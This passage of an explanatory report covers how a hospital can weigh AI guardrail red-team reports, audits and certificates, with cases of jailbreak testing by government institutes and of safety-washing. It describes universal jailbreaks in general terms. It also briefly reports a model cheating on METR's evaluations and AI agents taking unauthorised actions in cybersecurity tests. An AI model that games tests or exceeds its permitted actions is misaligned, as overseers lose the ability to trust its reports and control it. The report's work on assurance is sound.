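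| Scope excluded | Spanish, photographs, the vendor's servers | The vendor kept testers away from known weaknesses |
| Failures | Two severe and five moderate, by definitions agreed beforehand | "Some findings" included a reliable way to get overdose advice |
| Repairs | The team confirmed six repairs in version 4.3; one severe failure remains | Nobody checked the repairs |
| Veto | The vendor could remove working attacks but not change conclusions | The vendor deleted the worst paragraph |

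None of this would help an attacker much, provided the summary describes any unrepaired failure only in general terms.

Evaluators' own guidance covers only part of the list. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that evaluators disclose at least the purpose of a test, the method, the version and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflict of interest. It recommends withholding details that could help attackers, and sharing different information with the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, who may need every detail. A hospital doesn't clearly belong to any of these groups. The guidance also doesn't cover disclosure of how many hours the testers spent or who could block publication.

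The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued a best-practice document in July 2026 that covers automated tests and excludes red-teaming. According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members of the network agreed at a 2025 meeting that reports should be transparent, repeatable in principle and clear to non-specialists. They had not settled how much to share when openness could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability, or how flexible a report template should be.

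OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published in May, comes closer to asking about effort. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the playbook covers the system tested, its access to tools, the methods for drawing out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. "Resources" could include testers' hours. The list doesn't mention vetoes, so a buyer has to ask about them separately.

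### What "no serious failure found" means

The UK's AI Security Institute has broken every system it has tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares tests of two models released six months apart. In both models, the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of harmful requests, for questions about biological misuse. The first jailbreak took 10 minutes and used a publicly known weakness, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. A pass-or-fail report would have failed both models without showing that the second took about 40 times as long to break.

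Effort matters even more when the testers find nothing. As a rough model, suppose a team is equally likely to find a serious failure in every hour it works, and needs *T* hours on average. Its chance of finding nothing in *t* hours is

e^(−*t*/*T*)

If a guardrail takes the team seven hours on average to break, a two-hour test will fail to break it about 75% of the time, and a 20-hour test about 6% of the time. Either test would almost always break a guardrail that takes ten minutes on average. So a buyer can use a clean two-hour test to rule out a terrible guardrail, but not a mediocre one.

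The rule of thumb for clean test cases also applies to hours of testing. If the three testers had found nothing in 120 hours, the hospital could be about 95% confident that the average time to break the product was at least 40 hours, a third of the total. But this estimate applies only to that team with that access, and it is optimistic if the testers repeated one another's ideas. The Frontier Model Forum warns that even expert teams may miss new methods, and that the most dangerous attacks may appear only after release, when many more people try.

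The team's skill matters as much as its hours. Suppose half of all guardrails are weak, and no team can break a strong one in the time available. If a skilled team would break 95% of the weak ones, a clean result lowers the chance that the product is weak from 50% to about 5%. If a careless team would break only 20% of the weak ones, a clean result lowers that chance only to about 44%. The hospital can check the team's skill by including an older version with a known weakness, without telling the testers which version it is.

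When testers find no failures, their report should describe what they tested rather than call the product secure, which would go far beyond their evidence. For example, they could write, "Three testers with the same access as a patient spent 120 hours on version 4.2 and found no way to get overdose advice past it. They did not test Spanish or photographs."

Comparisons between model versions need to be detailed. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, citing its own offline tests and internal and external jailbreak testing. A buyer would learn more from how many hours equally skilled testers needed to break each model.

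### The government institutes' tests of Anthropic and OpenAI

In the best-documented case of confidential red-teaming, CAISI and the UK institute tested the two companies' safeguards under voluntary agreements. Both companies described the work in September 2025.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, guardrails against jailbreaks. Anthropic gave the testers models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, documents about the safeguards' design and known weaknesses, and the classifiers' live scores. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model, then adapt it as Anthropic added protections.

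OpenAI gave the UK institute unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, its internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off certain protections, including account bans, so testers could examine the rest separately. Few hospitals could get a vendor to agree to similar access.

The institute began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards after each round and the institute attacked them again, producing more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product or how it enforced its rules, and to others by training its classifiers further. Anthropic restructured its safeguards after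 one universal jailbreak, because a patch would have stopped only that attack.

These results are good evidence that repeated testing with deep access finds real problems, but weaker evidence of how safe the products became. According to OpenAI, the UK institute thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end, when finding a universal attack took sophisticated methods and set off many alarms. An ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account first, but this is a prediction because OpenAI had switched off bans for the tests. OpenAI also notes that real attackers lack the access the institute had, so some of the failures would be much harder for them to find.

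The companies described the kinds of access they gave the institutes, the weaknesses in broad terms, and examples of repairs. They reasonably withheld working attacks, but they also left out how many hours the institutes spent, how many failures there were at each level of severity, and what remained unrepaired. OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of other safeguard testing across three campaigns, but did not say in the same post how many failures that testing found.

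The institutes added little in public. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that its testers had non-public tools and details of the safeguards, then refers readers to the companies' posts for the findings. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, did the same. The companies whose products failed these tests therefore provided the main public accounts of the testing.

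OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, discloses more about the testers' effort. OpenAI reported that the UK institute spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. The institute could not check whether the final set-up worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem.

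The next part of the system card covers separate campaigns by outside red teams and reports that the final version blocked "all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from these campaigns". A hurried buyer could mistakenly think this includes the institute's jailbreak. The claim covers only the outside teams' attacks that someone had verified and rated as severe. It shows that OpenAI had dealt with known attacks, but a new six-hour effort might still have succeeded.

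### What secrecy protects and what it can suppress

Without confidentiality agreements, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably not have given anyone unprotected models or the design of their safeguards. Confidentiality also protects users, since publishing a working attack before the developer fixes the flaw helps anyone who wants to copy it. But these agreements can also prevent testers from telling buyers that a product is bad.

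METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has been unusually open about the confidentiality terms it works under. METR (2026) tested the capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, not its safeguards, under a standard confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve the report. The two organisations informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions or soften its tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

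OpenAI approved an unflattering report in which METR said it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. Sato, who works at METR, listed the redactions from an earlier report on GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some background to an interim report. Sato says these redactions didn't affect the report's conclusions.

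This is evidence that a vendor with a veto doesn't always use it to hide bad news. It can't show how often vendors do hide bad news, because readers never see the blocked reports. The vendor and testers could solve this by announcing each engagement before it starts and setting a date by which they will publish at least a short summary. Buyers would then know to ask why if no summary appeared.

Testers may also soften a report to keep their access. In September 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described fears in Britain that only Washington would review the leading models. According to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan,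 2026), the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from UK testers until American officials had checked them. In October, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access but would not promise that the arrangement was permanent.

Weeks before Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the institute had published embarrassing results about its predecessor, Mythos 5. In cybersecurity tests, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of those actions involved Mythos 5. Anthropic paused some outside cybersecurity evaluations and tightened its controls. None of these reports describes the decision on Mythos 5.1 as retaliation, and the White House's request is another possible explanation. The institute published its results even though its access depended on Anthropic's consent, but a small private red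 team that needs the vendor's next contract would find that harder.

A better confidentiality agreement would let the vendor delay publication of working attack methods until it had repaired the product, but would always let the testers publish the seven facts in the summary. The testers would also need the same exceptions for urgent warnings that the hospital wants in its own agreement.

### Safe harbours and flaw disclosure

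Researchers and customers find many flaws by trying things on the live product, outside any paid engagement. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* covers a workshop at which Rumman Chowdhury, head of Humane Intelligence, criticised a system in which companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Outsiders who run their own tests haven't signed a confidentiality agreement, but a vendor's terms of use may forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, and testers who try this risk losing their accounts or being sued.

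In March 2024, researchers led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed two protections, and hundreds of people signed an open letter in support. A legal safe harbour would commit the company not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Independent reviewers would help decide who qualified, so that companies couldn't protect only friendly researchers.

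American law only partly protects red-teamers. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, but the policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and research on bias or dangerous medical advice may not count as security research. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the ban on bypassing digital locks. It found that researchers' difficulties came largely from other sources, such as terms of use and account suspensions, which are obstacles vendors can remove themselves.

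Some vendors have given researchers partial protection. OpenAI extended its safe harbour for security research to cover work on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research, though the researchers still found its scope unclear. At the time of the open letter, Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide whether someone had acted in good faith, so a researcher with an embarrassing finding would depend on the company's goodwill. Vendors also reasonably worry that a malicious user who is caught could claim to have been doing research.

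Companies also pay for reports of flaws through bounty programmes. OpenAI selected researchers "via invitation and application" for its bounty on universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 (quoted in thezvi, *GPT 5.5*). Anthropic values public bounties for bringing in many varied reports, while specialist teams find subtler problems. The company running a bounty may still choose who takes part, what counts and whether anyone can publish.

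Coordinated disclosure gives the person who finds a flaw more power. In ordinary software, they report it privately and may publish after a deadline, often 90 days, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. The delay protects users at first, and the deadline puts pressure on a slow vendor. Coordinated disclosure suits AI products less well. A vendor can often patch ordinary software in days, but fixing a guardrail may require retraining it, and the retrained version may still fail against a variation of the attack. The same jailbreak may also work on several companies' products, so telling one vendor leaves the others exposed.

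In 2025 Longpre and a larger group proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and a central body to pass each report to every affected company. Such a body would help a hospital whose guardrail vendor builds on another company's model, since the vendor might otherwise never hear of a flaw in that model.

Without waiting for an industry-wide scheme, a hospital can write a contract that protects its staff and hired testers from suspension or legal action while they follow agreed rules. The contract can also require the vendor to acknowledge a reported flaw within three days and repair or explain it within 90. For a severe failure, the vendor's incident report to its other customers should also tell them what to switch off until a repair is available.

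## What an audit report or certificate attests

Vendors share certificates more readily than red-team findings because certificates don't include working attacks. Certificates also include little other information, so a buyer has to examine the organisations and documents behind them.

### The chain behind a certificate

A sound certificate depends on a standard, an auditor, an accreditor and a report. The standard lists the requirements. The auditor, called a certification body if it issues certificates, assesses the vendor against them. The accreditor checks that the auditor is competent and impartial. The report states what the auditor examined, called the scope, and the date or period it covers.

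ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, was published in December 2023. A companion standard sets the rules for the bodies that certify companies against it, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*. ANAB, an American accreditor, lists the companion standard among the documents it uses (*ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)*). In November 2025, the British accreditor UKAS accredited its first certification body for ISO/IEC 42001, the standards company BSI, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025). That accreditation covers BSI's ability to judge how companies manage AI, not its ability to test guardrails.

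Without a standard, the auditor has to use criteria that the vendor may have written. Without an independent auditor, the vendor is assessing itself. Linford & Co's *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* describes a vendor that had produced its own "SOC 2", a type of security report that only an accounting firm can sign. Without a stated scope, a vendor can use a certificate for its consulting arm to advertise its guardrail.

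A missing accreditor is harder to notice because a certificate looks much the same without one. Readynez's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification and Accreditation* warns that some certification bodies may offer unaccredited audits while accreditation programmes are still developing. The hospital should ask who accredited the certification body and whether that accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001, then look up the body in the accreditor's directory.

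Most other AI assurance services have no accreditor. The UK government considered accrediting assurance firms in general but decided in 2025 that the market was too immature. The firms' services varied so much that it would have been hard to write requirements for all of them. The government also worried that certifying methods, such as those for bias audits, could imply that experts agreed on best practice when they did not.

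### SOC 2 reports

A SOC 2 report concerns a company's controls, which are the procedures and technical measures it uses to keep its promises to customers. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria. Every report covers security, meaning protection against unauthorised access. The company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", meaning that the system processes data completely, accurately and on time.

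In a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often several months. Suppose a guardrail vendor requires a manager to approve anyone who wants to read patients' messages. A Type I auditor checks that the rule exists and would protect the messages if staff followed it. A Type II auditor also takes a sample of the people who read messages during the period and checks that each was approved.

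AICPA's *Illustrative SOC 2® Report with Illustrative System Description* (2023) has four main parts: a statement by the vendor's management, a description of the system, the auditor's opinion, and the tests with their results. The vendor is responsible for the first two. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, explains in its *Illustrative Type 2 SOC 2® Report* (2023) that the auditor judges whether the description is fair and whether the controls gave "reasonable assurance" that the vendor met its commitments. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. If the vendor never committed to a miss rate, the auditor has no such commitment to check.

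Auditors also test samples. If staff skipped the manager's approval 5% of the time, an auditor who checked 25 cases at random would have a 28% chance of finding nothing wrong.

A hospital that sends patients' messages to a vendor's servers has good reason to want a Type II report, because a black-box test can't show who reads those messages. But a guardrail that runs on secure servers can still miss half of all overdose recommendations. Even an audit that covers "processing integrity" would probably establish only that the guardrail processed every message as designed. The report is more useful if the vendor lists a monthly test of the miss rate among its controls, because the auditor can then check that somebody ran the test.

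### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and bias audits

ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the standard "does not certify products or services". The certification body checks the vendor's management system, meaning its policies and processes for developing, providing or using AI. The vendor must assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, look after its data, and keep improving how it does these things. A certified vendor is therefore more likely to have someone responsible for errors and a procedure for correcting them, but the hospital still doesn't know how many errors there are.

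The vendor also has a lot of freedom in setting the certificate's scope. According to the AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, the certified "organisation" can be a single department, and a new company may be able to get a certificate before it is fully operational. The hospital should check that the scope includes the team that builds and runs its guardrail, and ask how long that team has followed the certified procedures.

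A bias audit, which some laws require, is closer to a product test, but it covers only the measures and data that the auditor used. BSI's algorithm-testing service uses the ISO/IEC 24027 standard to make its bias measurements consistent, but someone still has to choose what to measure.

Suppose an auditor compares a guardrail's false alarm rates and finds that it blocks 1.0% of harmless answers in English and 1.1% in Spanish. The vendor can truthfully advertise that an independent audit found almost no difference between the languages. But the auditor didn't measure how many dangerous answers the guardrail misses. If it misses 4% in English and 20% in Spanish, Spanish-speaking patients are in much more danger.

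### AIUC-1 and other AI-specific schemes

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents written by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup. In July 2026, AIUC sent its requirements to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* says that outside auditors assess a vendor's controls, while AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate.

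AIUC-1 is more informative about a product than SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001 because it requires expert third parties to test the product at least every three months. They must test for harmful answers, answers outside the agent's job, invented information, misuse of tools such as payment systems, and any other high-risk outputs on the vendor's own list of risks. A hospital considering a certified chatbot should check that overdose advice is on that list and ask for the latest test results.

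Some requirements are looser. A vendor must "implement or document" guardrails against catastrophic misuse, such as getting help with biological weapons, so documentation alone may be enough. Human review of high-risk answers is optional, and so is a way for people to intervene while the agent is working. Two certified agents can therefore have quite different protections.

The standard also requires vendors to avoid revealing too many technical details in public. This is a sensible defence against attackers, but a vendor could cite it to avoid answering a buyer's awkward questions. The requirement concerns public release, so it is a poor reason to withhold details from a hospital that has signed a confidentiality agreement.

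Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to certify. AIUC proposed a definition to the Financial Stability Board that covers software that can choose and carry out actions. A guardrail that only scores messages would not qualify as an agent, but AIUC counts guardrails as part of the larger system around one. The chatbot's certificate might therefore cover the hospital's guardrail, but only when used with that chatbot.

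Zeltser's larger concern is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. No outside accreditor checks its work. Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC accredited, describes another conflict in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). AIUC staff look for gaps in a client's controls, help the client close them, and then run the tests. Schellman only audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a strict boundary between auditing and consulting, and two of its authors work at AIUC.

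AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that certification shows only that a vendor met certain criteria, and that a bank would still have to find out whether the controls worked in its own setting. AIUC also acknowledged its commercial interest and warned that relying on a few assurance providers could give many buyers false confidence at once.

Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, auditors should check that a company has independent audits at least once a year and after significant changes, and look for records of red-teaming by independent specialists. Such records show that testing took place, but a buyer would still have to read the red team's summary to find out how thorough it was.

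### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion with very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show this difference. The levels are for audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models, and cover a company's security and decision-making as well as its products. The costs below are the paper's estimates and are very uncertain.

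| Level | Access | What the auditors still take on trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks or a few months of sending messages to several versions of one system, with its safety filters on or off, plus a few internal documents | What the company tells them is largely true | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months of partial access to the models' internals, with test logs, safety documents, records of computing use and staff interviews | The areas they sampled are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
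| 3: high | Years of full access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams, with surprise inspections and physical tests of chips | Nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or broken well-studied encryption | Several million dollars a year |

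At level 1, the auditors might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They could have missed an ability that takes more skill to draw out, and they would not know about a second system the company hadn't mentioned. At level 2, they rerun some of the company's tests, which can expose results the company chose because they were favourable. They also check that the model they tested is the one customers use.

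Brundage and colleagues call level 1 the peak of current practice because most outside assessments don't reach it. Assessors usually work from public information and products. When a company gives them more access, it does so under a private contract and can influence the timing, the scope and what the assessors publish. The British and American government institutes that tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards in 2025 had roughly level 1 access, and in some respects more. In some other industries, a level 1 assessment would be too limited to count as an audit.

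The paper forecast in January 2026 that level 2 would be possible by mid-year if companies and auditors invested in protecting secrets and agreed on methods. It gave no firm date for the higher levels. Level 3 auditors would need to account for nearly all of a company's computing power, which is technically difficult, to be sure that the company had not secretly trained another model. They would also need automatic monitoring of every important system, and someone other than the audited company would have to pay them.

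Level 4 is modelled on arms-control verification, where each side assumes that the other may cheat. It would require tamper-evident records across all of a company's machines and hardware that can prove what it has been running. Current hardware is far from meeting that standard, as the theft of signing keys from secure enclaves in 2025 showed. The paper suggests that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment. Those dates look optimistic. Some of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that would benefit from more auditing, such as METR and Apollo Research.

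A hospital will not pay $300,000 to audit a $5,000 guardrail, but it can still use the table's third column by asking an auditor what would have to be true for the conclusion to hold. If the conclusion depends on the vendor having told the truth about its test results, the hospital has little more than the vendor's word.

### Reading an imagined report

Suppose the guardrail vendor sends the hospital an audit report in December 2026. On the first page, the auditor gives an unqualified opinion (one without reservations) that the vendor's controls were suitably designed and worked effectively "in all material respects". The table shows what the hospital finds later in the report. All the wording is invented.

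| Part | Wording in the report | What the hospital should notice |
|---|---|---|
| Product | "The vendor's content safety service" | The vendor sells three guardrails under that name |
| Version | "Version 4.2, in the vendor's test environment" | The hospital would get version 4.3 on live servers, and the report gives no threshold |
| Exclusions | "Languages other than English; models supplied by other companies" | If the guardrail relies on another company's model, the auditor left out the part that makes the decisions |
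| Exceptions | "3 of 25 threshold changes had no recorded approval" | Someone may have weakened the guardrail without anyone checking |
| Reliance on the vendor | "Management represented that the miss rate was 3%" | The auditor did not test the miss rate |
| Period | "1 January to 30 June 2026" | The report says nothing about the past five months |

An exception is a case where the auditor found that a control had failed. An auditor can record several exceptions and still give an unqualified opinion if they don't seem serious enough overall. The hospital may consider them serious, because changing the threshold changes the miss rate. The auditor sampled 25 changes, so the true share that were unapproved could be from about 3% to 31%. The vendor has added a note saying it has since retrained its staff, but the auditor hasn't tested whether that helped.

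The 3% miss rate is the vendor's own figure, but it is the easiest part to misread because it appears in an audited report under an accounting firm's letterhead. On the earlier scale for grading evidence, it would be grade 1, the lowest.

The hospital should also ask why the auditor excluded other languages. The vendor may not have wanted to pay for the extra work, or it may have refused access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to explain each exclusion, and to assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good explanation. They also suggest that when a company publishes only a summary, the auditor should confirm that it is fair.

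The vendor may offer a letter stating that nothing important has changed since June. Because the vendor writes that letter, the hospital should also ask for the change log. It should ask which of the three guardrails the auditor examined, and test the miss rate of version 4.3 in English and Spanish. The hospital can conclude from the report that the vendor had an approval process for threshold changes in the first half of 2026 and usually followed it.

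### How findings go stale

A finding about an AI product can become outdated long before its certificate expires. Brundage and colleagues warn that some conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. This can happen even if the vendor keeps the same model but changes the threshold, the instructions, the sources the model searches, or the rule for which customers get which model. A new jailbreak can also make an old finding wrong without any change to the product.

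Suppose there is a 10% chance each week that a vendor changes something important. The set-up the auditor examined would then have about a 25% chance of lasting three months and less than a 1% chance of lasting a year, so an annual certificate would nearly always be out of date before it expired. Even AIUC-1's quarterly tests could miss a change for a while, since a vendor could switch models between tests. AIUC-1 requires vendors to test important changes before release, but the vendor does this testing itself and decides which changes need formal approval.

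Thorough certification can be so slow that a guardrail is out of date before it is certified. The UK government cites a 2021 survey in which certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, took six months to a year on average. According to the AIQI Consortium, no widely adopted standard fully addresses how a system's performance changes when a company retrains or replaces its model.

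Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification". Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and define what counts as a material change. If a condition no longer held, the certificate would be automatically flagged or downgraded until an auditor reviewed the change. Once or twice a year, auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as who makes safety decisions. They would also do a review after a new release or serious incident. Software would continuously watch for changes in the product's behaviour.

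AIUC has made a similar suggestion to financial regulators. Its list of material changes includes new models, instructions, tools, permissions, customer groups and threats. AIUC recommends retesting only what a change could have affected, provided the company can show that the rest is unaffected. Each system's record would show whether it was approved, restricted, suspended or due for reassessment.

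Deciding which changes are material is hard. If trivial edits suspend a certificate, buyers will soon ignore suspensions. If only a new model suspends it, a vendor can loosen the threshold and keep its certificate. Automatic expiry could also discourage urgent repairs, because a vendor that fixes a jailbreak might lose its certificate for several weeks.

The hospital can put a simple version of live certification in its contract. The auditor's findings would count as evidence only for the version, threshold and rules named in the report, and for no more than 12 months. After any change to these, the hospital would rerun its own test cases and keep the free filter on until the guardrail passed. The vendor could release an urgent repair immediately if it told the hospital the same day.

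## Safety-washing in the assurance market

Safety-washing means presenting a product or company as safe on evidence that doesn't show it is safe. It doesn't require forgery. In the imagined audit of the hospital's guardrail, the auditor could write an honest, accurate report, and the vendor could still print "independently audited" on the brochure for a version the auditor never saw.

### How honest auditors end up selling weak audits

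In most audits, the company that wants the certificate pays the auditor, an arrangement called "auditee pays." The company also chooses the auditor, negotiates the scope and fee, and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. An auditor who reports serious faults may lose the client, and receives no payment from the buyers, such as hospitals, who would benefit from knowing about those faults.

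Weak auditing can spread under this arrangement even if no auditor softens a finding. Suppose a strict auditor fails half its clients each year, a lenient one fails a tenth, and half of the clients that fail switch to the other auditor. If both start with 100 clients, the strict one has 80 after a year and eventually settles at about 33, while the lenient one ends up with about 167.

Credit ratings offer some evidence that payment also affects the findings. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

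Scope is the easiest part of an audit to cut, because the certificate looks the same afterwards. The auditor has little reason to object if the report mentions the exclusion somewhere, and the client can advertise the result as if the audit had covered everything.

In 2021 HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, announced that an audit had found its assessments to work as advertised on fairness and bias. It had hired the auditing firm ORCAA to examine one use of its products, a ready-made assessment for people early in their careers. Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, read the report and wrote in Fast Company that it didn't support so broad a conclusion. The audit had not examined the features that critics objected to most, facial analysis (which HireVue dropped at around the same time) and predictions of employees' performance. ORCAA may have done exactly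 what its contract asked. An auditor can protect itself and buyers with a contract clause that requires its approval for any public statement about its findings.

Price and speed put pressure on auditors too. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026) describes dozens of software companies that promise SOC 2 reports, which cover a company's security controls, within weeks or even hours. These companies can't sign the reports, so many refer customers to accounting firms, often small ones. Auditors told the magazine that the promises push firms to tick boxes. These auditors compete with the fast firms, so they have an interest in saying this, but their reasoning is sound, because an auditor who has agreed to finish in a week can't wait for evidence that takes a month to collect.

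The referrals create a second conflict of interest. If a software platform sends an audit firm 200 clients a year, the firm has much more to lose by annoying the platform than by annoying any one client. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) warns auditors about platforms that sell the audit as part of a package, set its fee and deadline, or claim a right to sit in on the auditor's talks with the client. Some contracts also forbid the auditor to disparage the platform, which could stop the auditor from telling a client that the platform's evidence is bad.

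*SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) describes procurement teams that demand a SOC 2 report and move on once the vendor hands it over. Chio runs a company that sells software for checking vendors, so this is also a sales argument. But if most buyers check only that a report exists, a vendor gains nothing by paying for a thorough one.

### The TRUSTe seal

A lax certificate can be worse than uninformative. TRUSTe certified websites' privacy practices and let the sites display its seal. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared certified sites with others, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software gave each site a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. The software also installed the sites' programs on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware.

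Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* reports that, in a sample of more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4% of TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the rest. On these figures, an untrustworthy site was about 2.2 times as likely as a trustworthy one to have the seal. Visitors should have taken the seal as a mild warning sign, although about 95% of certified sites were trustworthy.

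Bad vendors can want a certificate more than good ones do. Suppose a guardrail certificate costs $10,000 and requires only paperwork. A good vendor that can win customers with a blind trial might gain only $5,000 in extra profit from the certificate, so it wouldn't buy it. A bad vendor would lose any trial, so the certificate is its best chance of a sale and might be worth $50,000. If the certifier added a product test that the bad vendor could pass only by spending $100,000 on improvements, the bad vendor would either give up on the certificate or improve its product.

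TRUSTe asked little of sites beyond what they already had to do. Its first listed rule was that they let people unsubscribe from emails, which federal law already required. By Edelman's account, TRUSTe had revoked two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Even if both claims are true, certified sites could still be worse than average if the applicants were bad enough to begin with. A stronger objection is that SiteAdvisor didn't measure compliance with TRUSTe's rules, which allowed a site to send its users hundreds of emails a week. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. The study shows that the seal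 misled people who took it as a sign of general good conduct, but not that TRUSTe broke its own rules. In 2014, however, the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it promised, and the company paid $200,000 to settle.

Edelman suggests that a worthless seal can survive if people are slow to learn that it is worthless. TRUSTe's founding members were reputable companies, and sites with more controversial practices joined later and benefited from the reputation those members had built. A hospital evaluating a new AI certificate should therefore ask which vendors have received it in the past few months, and give less weight to the famous ones that received it first.

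Payment by the certified sites doesn't fully explain TRUSTe's result. A rival scheme, BBBOnLine, set somewhat stricter requirements, and Edelman found that its seal appeared to be a sign of a trustworthy site, though of limited value.

### Delve

Delve, an American startup founded in 2023, sells software that is supposed to help companies quickly obtain SOC 2 reports and other security and privacy credentials. It doesn't assess AI safety, but its customers included well-known AI companies, and a hospital vetting an AI vendor would receive the same kind of report.

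In late December 2025, an anonymous sender emailed hundreds of Delve's customers, claiming that the company had left a spreadsheet of links to their audit reports open to the public and that the reports were fraudulent. Delve's chief executive confirmed that the spreadsheet had been public and linked to draft reports, but said the claims about the audits were falsified.

DeepDelver (2026) made the accusations at length in *Delve* in March. The anonymous writer claimed to work for a Delve customer and to have compared notes with people at other customers. DeepDelver alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions, gave customers invented evidence to adopt, and relied on audit firms that signed without proper checks.

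The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports. DeepDelver searched them for distinctive sentences, some of them ungrammatical, and found the same ones in 492 or 493 of the files. Chio and others describe this as 493 nearly identical reports, but the search shows only that the reports shared passages. DeepDelver also says that customers contributed only a signature, a short company description, a network diagram and an organisation chart, and that everything else came from a template.

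The reports' conclusions are harder to explain than their shared wording, since honest auditors reuse text too. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type II reports in the leak, which each cover a period of time, stated that the client had made no significant changes to key staff or their roles, lost no customers and had no security incidents. Even if each client had a 99% chance of no such staff changes, the chance that all 259 had none would be only about 7%. DeepDelver also says that some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the client had filled in its own sections.

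A possible innocent explanation is that these were drafts and auditors replaced the stock conclusions later. To rule it out, someone would have to compare the drafts with the signed reports and the auditors' working papers.

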